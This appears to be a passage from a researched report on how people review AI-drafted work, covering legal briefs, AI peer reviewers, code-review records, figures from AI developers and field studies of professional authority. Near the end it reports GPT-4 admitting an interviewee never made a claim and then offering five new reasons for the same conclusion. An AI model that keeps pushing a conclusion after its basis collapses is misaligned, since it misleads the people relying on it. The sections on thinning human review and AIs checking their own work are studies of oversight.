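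Participants with an AI partner rated their own responsibility at 48 on average, compared with 41 for those with a human partner. In another study, where the team had lent customers more than they could repay, the averages were 59 and 48. The difference was similar or larger when participants judged an imaginary employee instead of themselves. It also appeared when the mistake was only a filing error that made another team work overtime.

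Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as working within limits that others have set, so they regard the human as the one who could have acted differently. In their analysis, ratings of autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants assigned responsibility before they rated autonomy, so blaming the employee may have led some to rate the employee as autonomous. The researchers also did not register their hypotheses in advance.

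The slider divided responsibility between two partners, so participants could blame the human less only by blaming the AI more. The result may therefore owe more to a reluctance to blame software than to a stronger sense of duty. Participants had no job to lose, and the imaginary teams had no senior colleague whom a preparer might expect to catch the mistake.

These studies also did not measure checking beforehand, which is different from accepting blame afterwards. In the Berlin experiment with circuit boards, people working after a robot felt just as responsible as people working alone but found fewer of the defects that the robot had missed. A preparer may sincerely accept responsibility for an AI draft without having read it closely enough to find its errors.

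### Errors on the page and errors of omission

Even a careful reader will find some errors much more easily than others. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in legal drafts. An error of commission is something wrong in the text, such as an invented case, a misquoted source or a false account of what a court decided. An error of omission is something missing, such as a relevant fact or a case that the court must follow.

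Suppose a junior lawyer uses AI to draft a brief, the written argument that a party submits to a judge. The brief asks a New York trial court to dismiss a claim and cites ten cases. A senior lawyer looks up all ten and finds that they exist, that the quotations are accurate and that each case supports the point it is cited for. This is thorough validation, and it would catch the invented citations for which courts have sanctioned lawyers. But if an appeals court whose decisions bind the trial judge rejected the same argument last year, and the brief doesn't mention that ruling, the brief is badly wrong even though everything in it is accurate.

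Nothing in the text leads the senior to the missing case. They have to start from the legal question and search for the decisions that govern it, as the junior should have done. Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work, so reviewing the output cannot be enough "even in principle". This is slightly too strong, because a specialist may remember last year's ruling and notice immediately that it is missing, and a search limited to binding decisions takes less time than rewriting the brief. But both methods require knowledge from outside the draft. A senior from another field of law could check all ten citations perfectly and not know that an eleventh case exists.

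The problem extends beyond invented examples. Williams reports that a New York judge said a major problem with AI-generated filings is that they neglect controlling appeals court decisions. People leave things out too, but a junior who relied on AI for the research may be unable to tell the senior which sources the AI searched.

Omissions also make AI drafting look more efficient than it is. Checking ten citations might take an hour, while repeating the legal research might take a day. A firm that checks only the citations will save a lot of time but find mainly errors in what the draft says. It may not learn what the draft left out until the other side's lawyers point it out.

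### AI as a reviewer

If people lack the time to check everything, AI might handle one of the review tiers, as it already does in some software teams. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested this by planting ten errors in each of ten published psychology papers. The AI models found nearly all of his first set of errors, so he made the test harder by deleting important information as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, for example, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

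The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. To create one of these, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported every measure and every excluded participant. Without that statement, a careful reviewer would ask whether the researchers had left out inconvenient results.

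Combining different systems helped considerably in Litvak's test, but much less than their number would suggest. His results table lists eleven systems. The best one missed 29 of the 100 errors, and the other ten together caught 22 of those. A single reviewer who caught 60 per cent of errors, independently of the best system, would have caught about 17 of the 29. If all the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100. Litvak also ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the repeats caught no additional errors. He did not try settings that would have made a model's answers vary more.

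The test has several weaknesses, most of which Litvak acknowledges. He used another AI model to decide whether a system's comments matched the planted errors, and checked only some of its decisions himself. He did not verify all 100 errors by hand. Nobody knows whether real papers contain the same mixture of errors, and if they contain more omissions, the systems would do worse. He ran the tests between March and June 2026 and warns that the ranking may already be out of date. But he cites a study in which Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and the best system found a similar share, 71.6 per cent.

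Litvak did not measure false positives, meaning comments that describe problems that don't exist. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. Many of the other comments may have been right, since the papers had faults of their own, but someone would have to check them. At three minutes per comment, this would take more than two and a half hours per paper. If most of the comments turned out to be wrong, reviewers might start dismissing them unread and miss the useful ones.

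In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, and the scientists judged whether each was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. GPT-5.2 met all three standards in 60 per cent of its criticisms, compared with 48 per cent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

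The design favoured AI in two ways. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, which prevented the dozens of doubtful comments that the systems in Litvak's test may have produced. The human reviewers had no limit and averaged nearly nine. The AI reviewers also had to support their criticisms with quotations, which helped them on the evidence standard, while the human reviewers had written ordinary reports for a journal editor. Most of the AI reviewers' mistakes came from unfamiliar methods in specialised fields, losing track of material in long papers and their supplements, or exaggerating minor problems. A preparer could waste a lot of time answering such criticisms.

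The AI reviewers also resembled one another much more than the human reviewers did. The criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for two humans. This is only indirect evidence about what they miss, because two reviewers may raise the same important problem and still overlook different ones. It is consistent, though, with Litvak's finding that different systems miss some of the same errors. No human had made about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel could widen the review. A second and a third would probably add less. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human ones, not replace them.

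Neither study had an AI model check its own draft. A model doing this would probably do worse than expected from Litvak's figures. If its first search missed the controlling case, a similar search during review would probably miss it too, and the brief would pass the second check without that case.

A model from another company should have somewhat different blind spots, and those of a lawyer who knows the field should differ more. Either could research the legal question without seeing the brief, then compare the cases found with those in the brief to spot omissions. This resembles the independent double check that the Sydney hospital required but its nurses rarely carried out, and it would take some of the time the firm had hoped to save.

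## Records from code review, journals and AI laboratories

Organisations' own records show what reviewers do over months of ordinary work, when nobody has planted any errors and new drafts keep arriving. Software companies have some of the most detailed records because developers review code in the same system that stores it.

A developer who wants to change a company's software usually prepares the change separately and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge it into the shared code. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works at Meta. The developer writes a summary of the change and lists the steps they took to test it. The proposal's page highlights every line added or removed and shows the results of automated tests. The developer then picks one or more reviewers, who can comment on particular lines, ask for changes,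 and accept or reject the proposal. One acceptance is enough to send the change on to further testing and then into the product. Code may therefore pass through only one tier of human review, and the reviewer can approve it with a single click.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on records the company shared, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools, so conditions for meeting the target were unusually favourable.

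In the first four months of 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many, and the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

Across the company, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. AI tools took on much of the extra work. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 per cent to 84 per cent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 per cent to 68 per cent. Automated review became more common than human review within months of the announcement.

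The approximate counts in the table combine these shares with the growth in volume. They show what happened to every 100 pull requests before the increase and to the corresponding 310 after it.

| Human review | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
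| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

He and colleagues call a review substantive if it includes a comment written by a person. This is only a rough guide to whether the reviewer examined the work. A reviewer can read 40 lines closely, find nothing wrong and approve them without comment, or object to a variable's name without asking whether the code does what it should. Many of the notes that auditors remembered were similarly about style.

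Code review logs record how many pull requests there were, how long each one waited and what people wrote about them. They do not show whether anyone understood the changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a change that passes its tests and reaches a reviewer as a short list of edits. The record may not show whether the tests covered the behaviour that mattered, or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. A company could check by asking reviewers to explain a sample of the changes they had approved.

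### How the queue got shorter

Completion times rose in 2025 and then fell. At the peak, 90 per cent of merged pull requests were completed within about 66 hours of the first edit. For those that received a written comment, the figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company was sending a smaller share of pull requests through this slower review rather than reviewing code faster, and late in the period it began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review. This is one way to avoid the growing backlog that the simple queueing model predicts.

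Reviewers do not seem to have trusted AI-authored code more than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-authored were just as likely to receive a human review. After the announcement, they also drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to decision. Automation bias would have produced the opposite pattern. The reduction in review seems more likely to result from volume and company policy, although the researchers do not know how the company decides which pull requests to label.

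After managers started using AI, their code output rose by about 86 per cent, more than any other group's, though probably from a low starting point. AI can therefore turn people who might otherwise review work into preparers, whose work someone else must check.

### Whether the code got worse

The company kept merging most of the changes its developers proposed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it declined from 91 to 85 per cent. The rate is weak evidence of quality, because a lenient reviewer also merges most changes.

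The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, is a better sign, and it fell slightly. Developers who made AI-labelled changes were also not disproportionately likely to follow them with a bug fix. They opened more fixes in the following week, but they also opened more new features, and the two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

These results are reassuring about sudden failures but not about slower ones. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and people were reading less of the code. The test of follow-up fixes counted only those by the original author. Reverts also became a smaller share of pull requests partly because developers opened more of other kinds. In the fitted model, developers opened 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes, but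 the records do not show whether these repaired old defects or new ones introduced by AI. He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how easy the code was to maintain. The evidence supports only their conclusion that quality did not suddenly drop.

The company did not assign AI tools at random, and early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. The researchers therefore compared each developer with their own earlier output, using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to allow for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

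The findings about review are even weaker evidence of cause and effect, because they come from one company over time, with no comparison company. The company chose to spend heavily on AI tools and expand automated approval. Another company with the same volume of code might have trained more reviewers or merged less of the code.

### Naming one reviewer

Meta has run a randomised test of a change to its review process. Its developers sometimes send a pull request to a whole team instead of one person, and everyone on the team may then assume somebody else will look at it, which psychologists call the bystander effect.

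In spring 2023, Rigby and colleagues divided 12,500 authors into two equal groups. When authors in one group sent a change to a team without naming an individual reviewer, Meta's system named one at random from the three reviewers it rated best for that code. The process stayed the same for the other group. Naming someone cut the time that changes spent in review, including waiting, by 11.6 per cent. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not alter significantly. Changes that already had an individual reviewer took no longer than before, although one developer worried that the named reviewers would neglect other work.

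Clear responsibility thus got people to start sooner without making them rush. The experiment did not measure whether they found more errors. In Cymek's control-room experiment, people checked more when they expected individual feedback, but Meta's reviewers were told only that a task was theirs. The named person was also likely to know the code, so part of the gain may have come from reaching someone competent straight away.

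Meta had less success in spreading the work. In an earlier experiment with 28,000 authors, the system moved less busy people up its list of recommended reviewers. Authors often ignored those who lacked experience of the code, and the share of changes for which authors chose the first name on the list fell from 30 to 20 per cent. The workload of the first-named reviewer fell by about 18 per cent, whereas a simulation on past reviews had predicted 73 per cent, and changes got through review no faster. A firm with too much AI-drafted work may also struggle to find extra reviewers, since people with spare time often can't judge the work.

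Both experiments took place before AI agents were writing most of a company's code. If agents double the number of requests each named reviewer receives, naming reviewers may do less to shorten the wait.

### Public projects and the arguments about them

Records from public software projects show a different pattern. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by AI agents received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14 per cent, the same as for code written by people. The paper comes from the same university as the study of the company that doubled its output and shares authors with it, so the different findings are unlikely to reflect a divide between rival research groups.

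The two sets of records do not strictly conflict. One covers agent-written changes in many public projects, whose maintainers may have become more careful after early enthusiasm. The other covers all changes at one company that deliberately automated its reviews. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite Yu and others (2026), who found that individual reviewers became more lenient towards agents over time, approving more and commenting less.

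The answer also depends on whom researchers count as a reviewer. For 40.1 per cent of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 per cent. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise. The developer may reasonably feel that they have reviewed the agent's work, but in a review chain they are the preparer, so their reading is a check on the AI but not a second tier of review.

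Because the numbers could support opposite conclusions, Agarwal and colleagues studied what software practitioners write about review. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and had AI models label the claims in a random sample of 3,100. They then mapped 26 factors and 67 relationships between them by hand, using AI to search the material.

Many practitioners argue that agents now produce code faster than people can review it. Some dislike swapping work they enjoy for work they do not, or complain that volunteers on public projects have to handle large numbers of poor contributions. Others think that AI can review its own code and that human review is no longer necessary. Another worry is that developers will gradually stop understanding their own systems, because they learned how those systems worked partly by reading each other's code. Based on these views, the researchers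 propose that AI's effect on software quality depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review.

This theory is built from opinions posted online. People who write about AI online are often early adopters, and some sell reviewing tools. AI may have written some of the posts. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge these problems and offer the theory for others to test. It is useful here mainly as evidence that practitioners worry about the loss of understanding, which review logs do not measure.

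### An academic journal that added editors

Peer review at an academic journal is closer to layered review in an office, because each paper passes through several people of different rank. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, analysed the records of *Organization Science*, a management journal that they help run. A managing editor first checks each paper for plagiarism and other obvious problems. A deputy editor then decides whether it deserves further attention. If so, a senior editor who knows the field better can reject it or send it to outside reviewers. The reviewers write reports and recommend a decision, but the senior editor makes it.

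The journal received 42 per cent more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. To see how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers ran the abstracts through Pangram, a program that estimates AI's involvement in writing a text. They also checked 230 full papers and found that heavy AI use in the abstract usually meant heavy use throughout. The table shows what happened to papers submitted after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

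| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Rejected before outside review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors rejected heavily AI-written papers more often, probably without knowing that AI had written them. The AI prose does not seem to have made them overrate these papers, perhaps because it was not especially polished. On standard measures, the AI-written abstracts were harder to read and contained more jargon. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI use and rejection was no longer significant, so authors with weaker papers may simply use AI more. The early tiers filtered out more of the AI-written papers, but the journal has no independent measure of quality, so these figures cannot show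 whether those decisions were right.

To do this filtering, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. As a result, the average workload of deputy editors and reviewers stayed about the same, and that of senior editors fell in some cases. Even so, some deputy editors handle more than 250 papers a year. Unlike the software company, the journal kept its tiers of human review by adding people faster than submissions grew. It could do so partly because its editors are volunteers, whereas a law firm or consultancy would have to pay for the same expansion. The researchers consider the journal's arrangement unsustainable.

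### Reviews written with AI

The reviewers have started using AI too, and more than 30 per cent of the journal's recent reviews show some sign of it. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper and allowed for each reviewer's habits. Reviews with high AI scores focused more on theory and less on data. They were also much harder to read, though no shorter.

If AI shifts a reviewer's attention away from the data, the reviewer may be less likely to notice problems with how the researchers collected it. However, the analysis counted words such as "theory" and "sample" and did not assess whether the comments were correct. A high AI score also does not prove that nobody read the paper, because a reviewer might study it carefully, make rough notes and have AI turn them into a report.

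The researchers found no detectable link between the AI scores of a paper's reviews and the editor's decision to reject it. They think it very likely that editors ignore AI-written reviews and rely on their own judgment or on the other reviewers. If so, the reviewing tier is partly nominal, and the editor now does evaluation that the reviewers were meant to do.

That is only one explanation, though. The overall rejection rate would also stay the same if editors followed AI-written reviews and those reviews recommended rejection about as often as human ones. The estimate is also imprecise, and is compatible with fully AI-written reviews lowering the chance of rejection by about 8 percentage points or raising it by about 16. A stronger test would be whether editors gave less weight to the AI-written report when a paper's reviewers disagreed.

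WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* includes an interview with Lamar Pierce, one of the researchers and the journal's editor-in-chief. He says journals should design a new way of evaluating research instead of adjusting the current one. He also insists that human authors must fully understand what their AI agents have done. The journal's records can show that an author or reviewer used AI to write, but not whether they fully understood what it did.

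### What AI developers report about their own staff

AI developers have handed more of their work to AI than most organisations have, and two of them have published figures on this. The figures are self-reported and measure different things. The table lists them alongside the share of AI-authored code at the software company.

| Organisation | Figure | What it counts | How the organisation measured it |
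|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | About 90% | Pull requests labelled as AI-authored | The company's own label |
| Anthropic | Over 80% | Code merged in May 2026 that Claude wrote | Internal records |
| Anthropic | 76% | Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | Judgment by Claude |
| OpenAI | Over half | Successful tasks in which a person intervened, among those that would take a person 4–8 hours | Judgment by an AI classifier |

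The 80 per cent figure for code written by AI does not measure how closely people check that code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes engineers as directing and reviewing Claude's work instead of typing code themselves. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An engineer who read every merged line would now have eight times as much to read as in 2024.

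The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports the same, but both articles draw on Anthropic's own account. They connect the problem to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the time taken by the other steps limits the gain from speeding up one step. Suppose a change takes six days to write and four to review. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the whole job takes 4.6 days instead of ten, and review takes up 87 per cent of that time.

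Anthropic has responded by adding an automated layer of review, in which Claude checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. In a test on past code, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website, claude.ai. That is useful, because those bugs had all got past the checks in use at the time. However, Anthropic gives no figure for false alarms. It also describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed in code they wrote, whereas Claude now writes most of the code it reviews and may overlook its own mistakes more often than theirs.

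The company also reports that staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less and less often. This is part of its evidence that Claude's code works. Claude itself judges the sessions, and counts one as a success if the agent clearly finished the task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent.

Fewer corrections could mean that the code is better or that engineers are checking less of it. Success on independent coding tests has also risen, so better code probably explains much of the drop. But a session in which an engineer misses a subtle bug would look much like one with no bug. Similarly, an approval without comment could mean that the reviewer missed a problem or that there was none.

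Staff surveys can add what people think about their work, but they have their own problems. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with its newest model than they would with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also notes the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report. The question was also about output, not how well anyone had supervised it.

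One Anthropic employee came closer to the problem when describing days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A single remark cannot show how common this is, but it describes someone who directs a great deal of work and, when that work fails, cannot give the explanation an accountable person would have to give.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a more direct measure of supervision. The company said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4–8 hours. The figure excludes tasks without a clear outcome.

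Many of these tasks succeeded only after someone had stepped in, which suggests that human supervision was still contributing to the results. But the figure does not distinguish researchers who caught a serious error from those who changed their minds about what they wanted. It also does not show whether researchers in the remaining tasks checked the finished work thoroughly and found nothing to correct, or used it without looking.

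OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, an average of about 25 hours of agent work per researcher per day. More of its researchers were also running four or more agents at once. They cannot have followed all of this work step by step alongside any work of their own, so their supervision must depend on choosing which parts to look at.

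## Interviews and surveys on who holds authority

A log can record that a senior approved a piece of work, but not whether the senior decided anything. Researchers have studied that by watching people at work and interviewing them. Most of the long field studies cover predictive AI, which scores or sorts cases such as loan applications, rather than software that writes drafts. But they follow professionals who kept their jobs while a system took over their decisions, so they show how people can keep formal authority over decisions they no longer make.

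### Experts who could no longer overrule AI

*‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) compares three organisations whose managers had handed a decision from experts to an AI system. The experts could not easily overrule the system, but they still had to present its decisions to the people affected, whom the paper calls clients even when they worked for the same company. Each researcher had studied one of the organisations at some time between 2018 and 2025. Together they spent about 380 days observing and held more than 130 interviews and informal conversations.

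| | German bank | Seed company | Consumer goods company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Loan consultants | Seed sorters | Recruiters |
| Their clients | Loan customers | Supply chain managers | Senior managers |
| What the AI decided | Who got a loan | Which seeds were good enough | Which candidates got an interview |
| How the experts explained it at first | Hid the AI's reasons and gave their own | Hid the AI's reasons and gave their own | Showed the AI's scores |
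| What they did later | Carried on as before | Combined the AI's images with their own knowledge | Helped redesign the AI's reports |
| How clients responded | With doubt, and some considered another bank | Relied more on the sorters | Relied more on the reports |

The bank's consultants used to approve loans themselves and could, for example, accept a borderline customer at a higher interest rate. From 2017 they typed in the customer's details and clicked a button, and the system granted or refused the loan. A refusal came with a page of reasons, and these often puzzled the consultants. One consultant could not see why a person with an above-average income and no debts should be refused for an "unstable financial situation".

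The consultants feared that if they admitted how little they decided, customers would see no need for them. They kept the screen turned away and offered reasons of their own, such as a new income threshold. "How should the customer know?" one asked. In a meeting a researcher observed, a consultant blamed the customer's credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted there must be an entry he did not know about. Customers rarely argued and could try another bank, so the consultants heard little criticism and did not change their approach.

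These consultants still answered for the decisions, but they made up some of their answers. A customer who is given invented reasons for a refusal cannot challenge the real ones. The same could happen when a client asks a partner why a report recommends something, and the partner, who neither wrote nor studied it, makes up a plausible reason.

The seed sorters had judged seeds by eye and touch, some of them for decades. The new machines sorted the seeds immediately after scanning them, which left no chance to reverse a decision. At first the sorters improvised explanations, telling supply chain managers that a batch was poor because of its colour. The managers complained because they needed more detail to decide which country to send the batch to. The two groups worked together constantly, so the sorters could not ignore the complaints. They studied the machine's images, noticed patterns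 they had never used before, and ran small research projects to see how these patterns related to results in the field. Managers came to rely on the sorters for evidence in disputes with buyers.

The recruiters started from a weaker position, because senior managers thought they knew more than the recruiters about what makes a good employee. When AI took over the shortlisting, recruiters welcomed its scores because they expected managers to find them harder to dismiss. Managers were impressed until they tried to use the scores. One asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiters then spent four months working with the AI's developers on a new report, which compared candidates with high- and low-performing employees and suggested interview questions. Managers began to use these reports to settle doubts about candidates.

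Mayer and colleagues define authority by whether clients accept an expert's decisions and advice. By that measure, the sorters and recruiters gained authority and the consultants lost it. The sorters never regained the power to overrule the machine, but they gained influence over what happened to the seeds afterwards. The recruiters lost control of the shortlist but influenced how managers read it, because they chose the comparison groups and wrote the descriptions of the scores. They presented the report as neutral AI output, so managers could easily miss how much of the recruiters' judgment it contained.

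According to Mayer and colleagues, experts respond differently depending on whether clients regard their knowledge as unique and whether the two meet often enough for the experts to learn what clients need. This is plausible, but the three organisations also differ in many other ways, and the study examined whether clients accepted the explanations, not whether the explanations were correct. Reviewers of AI drafts also have an advantage over all of these experts, since they can normally rewrite a draft or refuse to sign it.

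### Assistant, arbiter and manager

The right to refuse may be of little use if it is hard to exercise. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about AI systems they had used for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in a mixed group that the researchers call management, which ranged from crew members at a multinational chain to a recruiting director. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the system.

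Lee and colleagues describe three roles for AI. As an assistant, it advises a worker, who makes the decision and answers for it. As an arbiter, it makes the decision, and the worker has to explain it to someone else. As a manager, it sets what workers are expected to do, and anyone who departs from this has to give reasons. In the second and third roles, workers may have to answer for results they did not decide. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry.

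The clinicians used AI as an assistant. One radiologist said, "We make the final call," and wanted the system to warn him when something such as poor image quality might limit its performance. He also thought experts and trainees needed different explanations, but the system gave everyone the same one. A firm that attaches one standard explanation to every AI draft would have this problem at each tier, because a junior needs enough reasoning to learn from and a partner needs to find the weak points quickly.

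The finance workers were in a similar position to the German loan consultants. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one said. A loan officer had two clients in similar circumstances, one approved and one refused, and could only apologise. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that had followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought these circumstances should count, but the system offered little opportunity to record them.

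The recruiting director's situation is closest to a senior reviewer's. He could disagree with the AI's recommendation, but his team usually followed it unless somebody had a very strong reason not to. Once the recommendation had appeared, he said, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." A senior reviewing an AI draft faces a similar imbalance, because they can approve it with a click but have to argue for rejecting it. A junior's draft creates some of the same pressure, but the senior can ask the junior why they wrote it.

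Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these patterns are. Each role also came from a different line of work, so some of the differences between roles may instead be differences between workplaces, such as hospitals and banks. A system's role depends on how people use it as well as on how it works. The same drafting tool could be an assistant to a senior employee with a free afternoon and, in effect, a manager to one with ten drafts due by five o'clock.

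### Professionals who kept the final say

Two earlier field studies looked at people who could still overrule the software but found it hard to understand. In *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide* (2021), Callen Anthony studied investment bankers who relied on analyses they did not fully understand. Some junior and senior bankers divided the work of producing and checking these analyses, while others shared it. When they divide the work, the junior may expect the senior to notice an unreasonable result, while the senior expects the junior to know how the software produced it. If they go through the analysis together, they are more likely to discover that neither can explain a number.

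Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), followed radiologists in three departments of an American hospital. The radiologists became less certain when AI tools disagreed with their first judgment, which happened often and without explanation. In one department, they regularly worked out how the AI's finding related to their own and used it in their conclusions. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this. They kept their authority but gained little from the AI, which had little influence on their final judgments.

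These radiologists were far from approving whatever a machine produced, likely in part because they had formed their own opinion from the scan. Both studies are about tools older than today's generative AI, which gives the reviewer a finished argument. A manager who first learns of a problem from an AI-drafted memo has no earlier opinion that the memo could contradict.

Authority can also pass to whoever interprets the software's output. Mayer and colleagues cite a study by Waardenburg and others (2022), in which police officers struggled to understand reports based on AI predictions and came to depend on the intelligence officers who explained them. In a consultancy or law firm, the interpreter could be the junior who wrote the prompts.

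### Advice from juniors

Interviews at Boston Consulting Group give some idea of how well juniors would teach senior colleagues about AI. In July and August 2023, researchers interviewed 78 consultants with one or two years' experience. The consultants had just taken part in an experiment in which they used GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, to advise a fictional clothing company. MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* reports that the researchers asked whether using AI might cause problems with managers and what could be done about them. The researchers then compared the answers with what generative AI specialists recommended at the time.

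Two of the researchers, Kate Kellogg and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, described the differences in SHRM's *Why Younger Workers Teaching Generative AI Can Be Risky*.

| Problem | Juniors' advice | Specialists' advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI gets things wrong | Have managers review prompts and responses | Set up a monitoring system and use models that link to their sources |
| Nobody can explain an answer | Explain the model's logic to managers | Do not use AI where an explanation is essential |
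| People trust AI too much | Train users to take ownership of their work | Show uncertainty on the screen and prompt users to reflect |

The juniors were in effect proposing layered review. The specialists thought that managers could not read all the prompts and responses. As Kellogg put it, "you really can't expect humans to be the double checks on accuracy." But the researchers only compared one set of advice with another and did not compare the results of following it. Links to sources help only if someone opens them, and they do not show what is missing from a draft.

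Review chains normally rely on the senior knowing more than the preparer. The consultants' managers, with five or more years' experience, presumably knew more about business strategy, while the juniors had experimented more with AI. The interviews suggest that this had not taught the juniors where AI fails. Kellogg said that people learning to use AI on their own tend to overestimate its accuracy. A senior who asks such a junior whether the output is reliable may get a confident but uninformed answer.

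The AI could make matters worse by convincing the junior first, so that the manager would receive a persuasive memo from someone who believed it. Kellogg described consultants asking the AI whether the company's staff had said, in the interviews supplied for the task, that the women's brand was better. The AI apologised, admitted that the interviewee had not said so, and gave five other reasons for the same conclusion. Lifshitz-Assaf said that AI improved the writing of recommendations whether they were right or wrong.

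The junior consultants also took the risks less seriously than they expected their managers to. Lifshitz-Assaf pointed out that juniors are not accountable for the outcome in the same way as managers, which makes the tool more tempting to them. But this account of managers' worries comes from the juniors. They were commenting on a 2023 model after limited experience, and people who have since used AI every day may understand it better.

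Seniors can still learn from juniors. UC Santa Barbara's *Inverted apprenticeships* treats this as something firms can organise, and says it works less well when leaders are indecisive about the technology. Kellogg also wanted such learning to continue, but recommended that firms test AI separately on each part of a task. In the clothing exercise, AI was good at writing up a recommendation but missed important points when it summarised the interviews. A manager who knew that would read the interviews and spend less time on the prose.

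### Reviewers who "let it go"

Even a senior who knows what to check needs time to do it. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang report that speakers on an industry panel for business students in New Zealand described a split between creators, who prompt AI to produce reports and proposals, and reviewers, who correct and endorse them. The creators may know little about the subject. A creator used to do about 80 per cent of the work on an advanced draft and a reviewer the rest. Tate and Yang say that reviewers now do more than 80 per cent.

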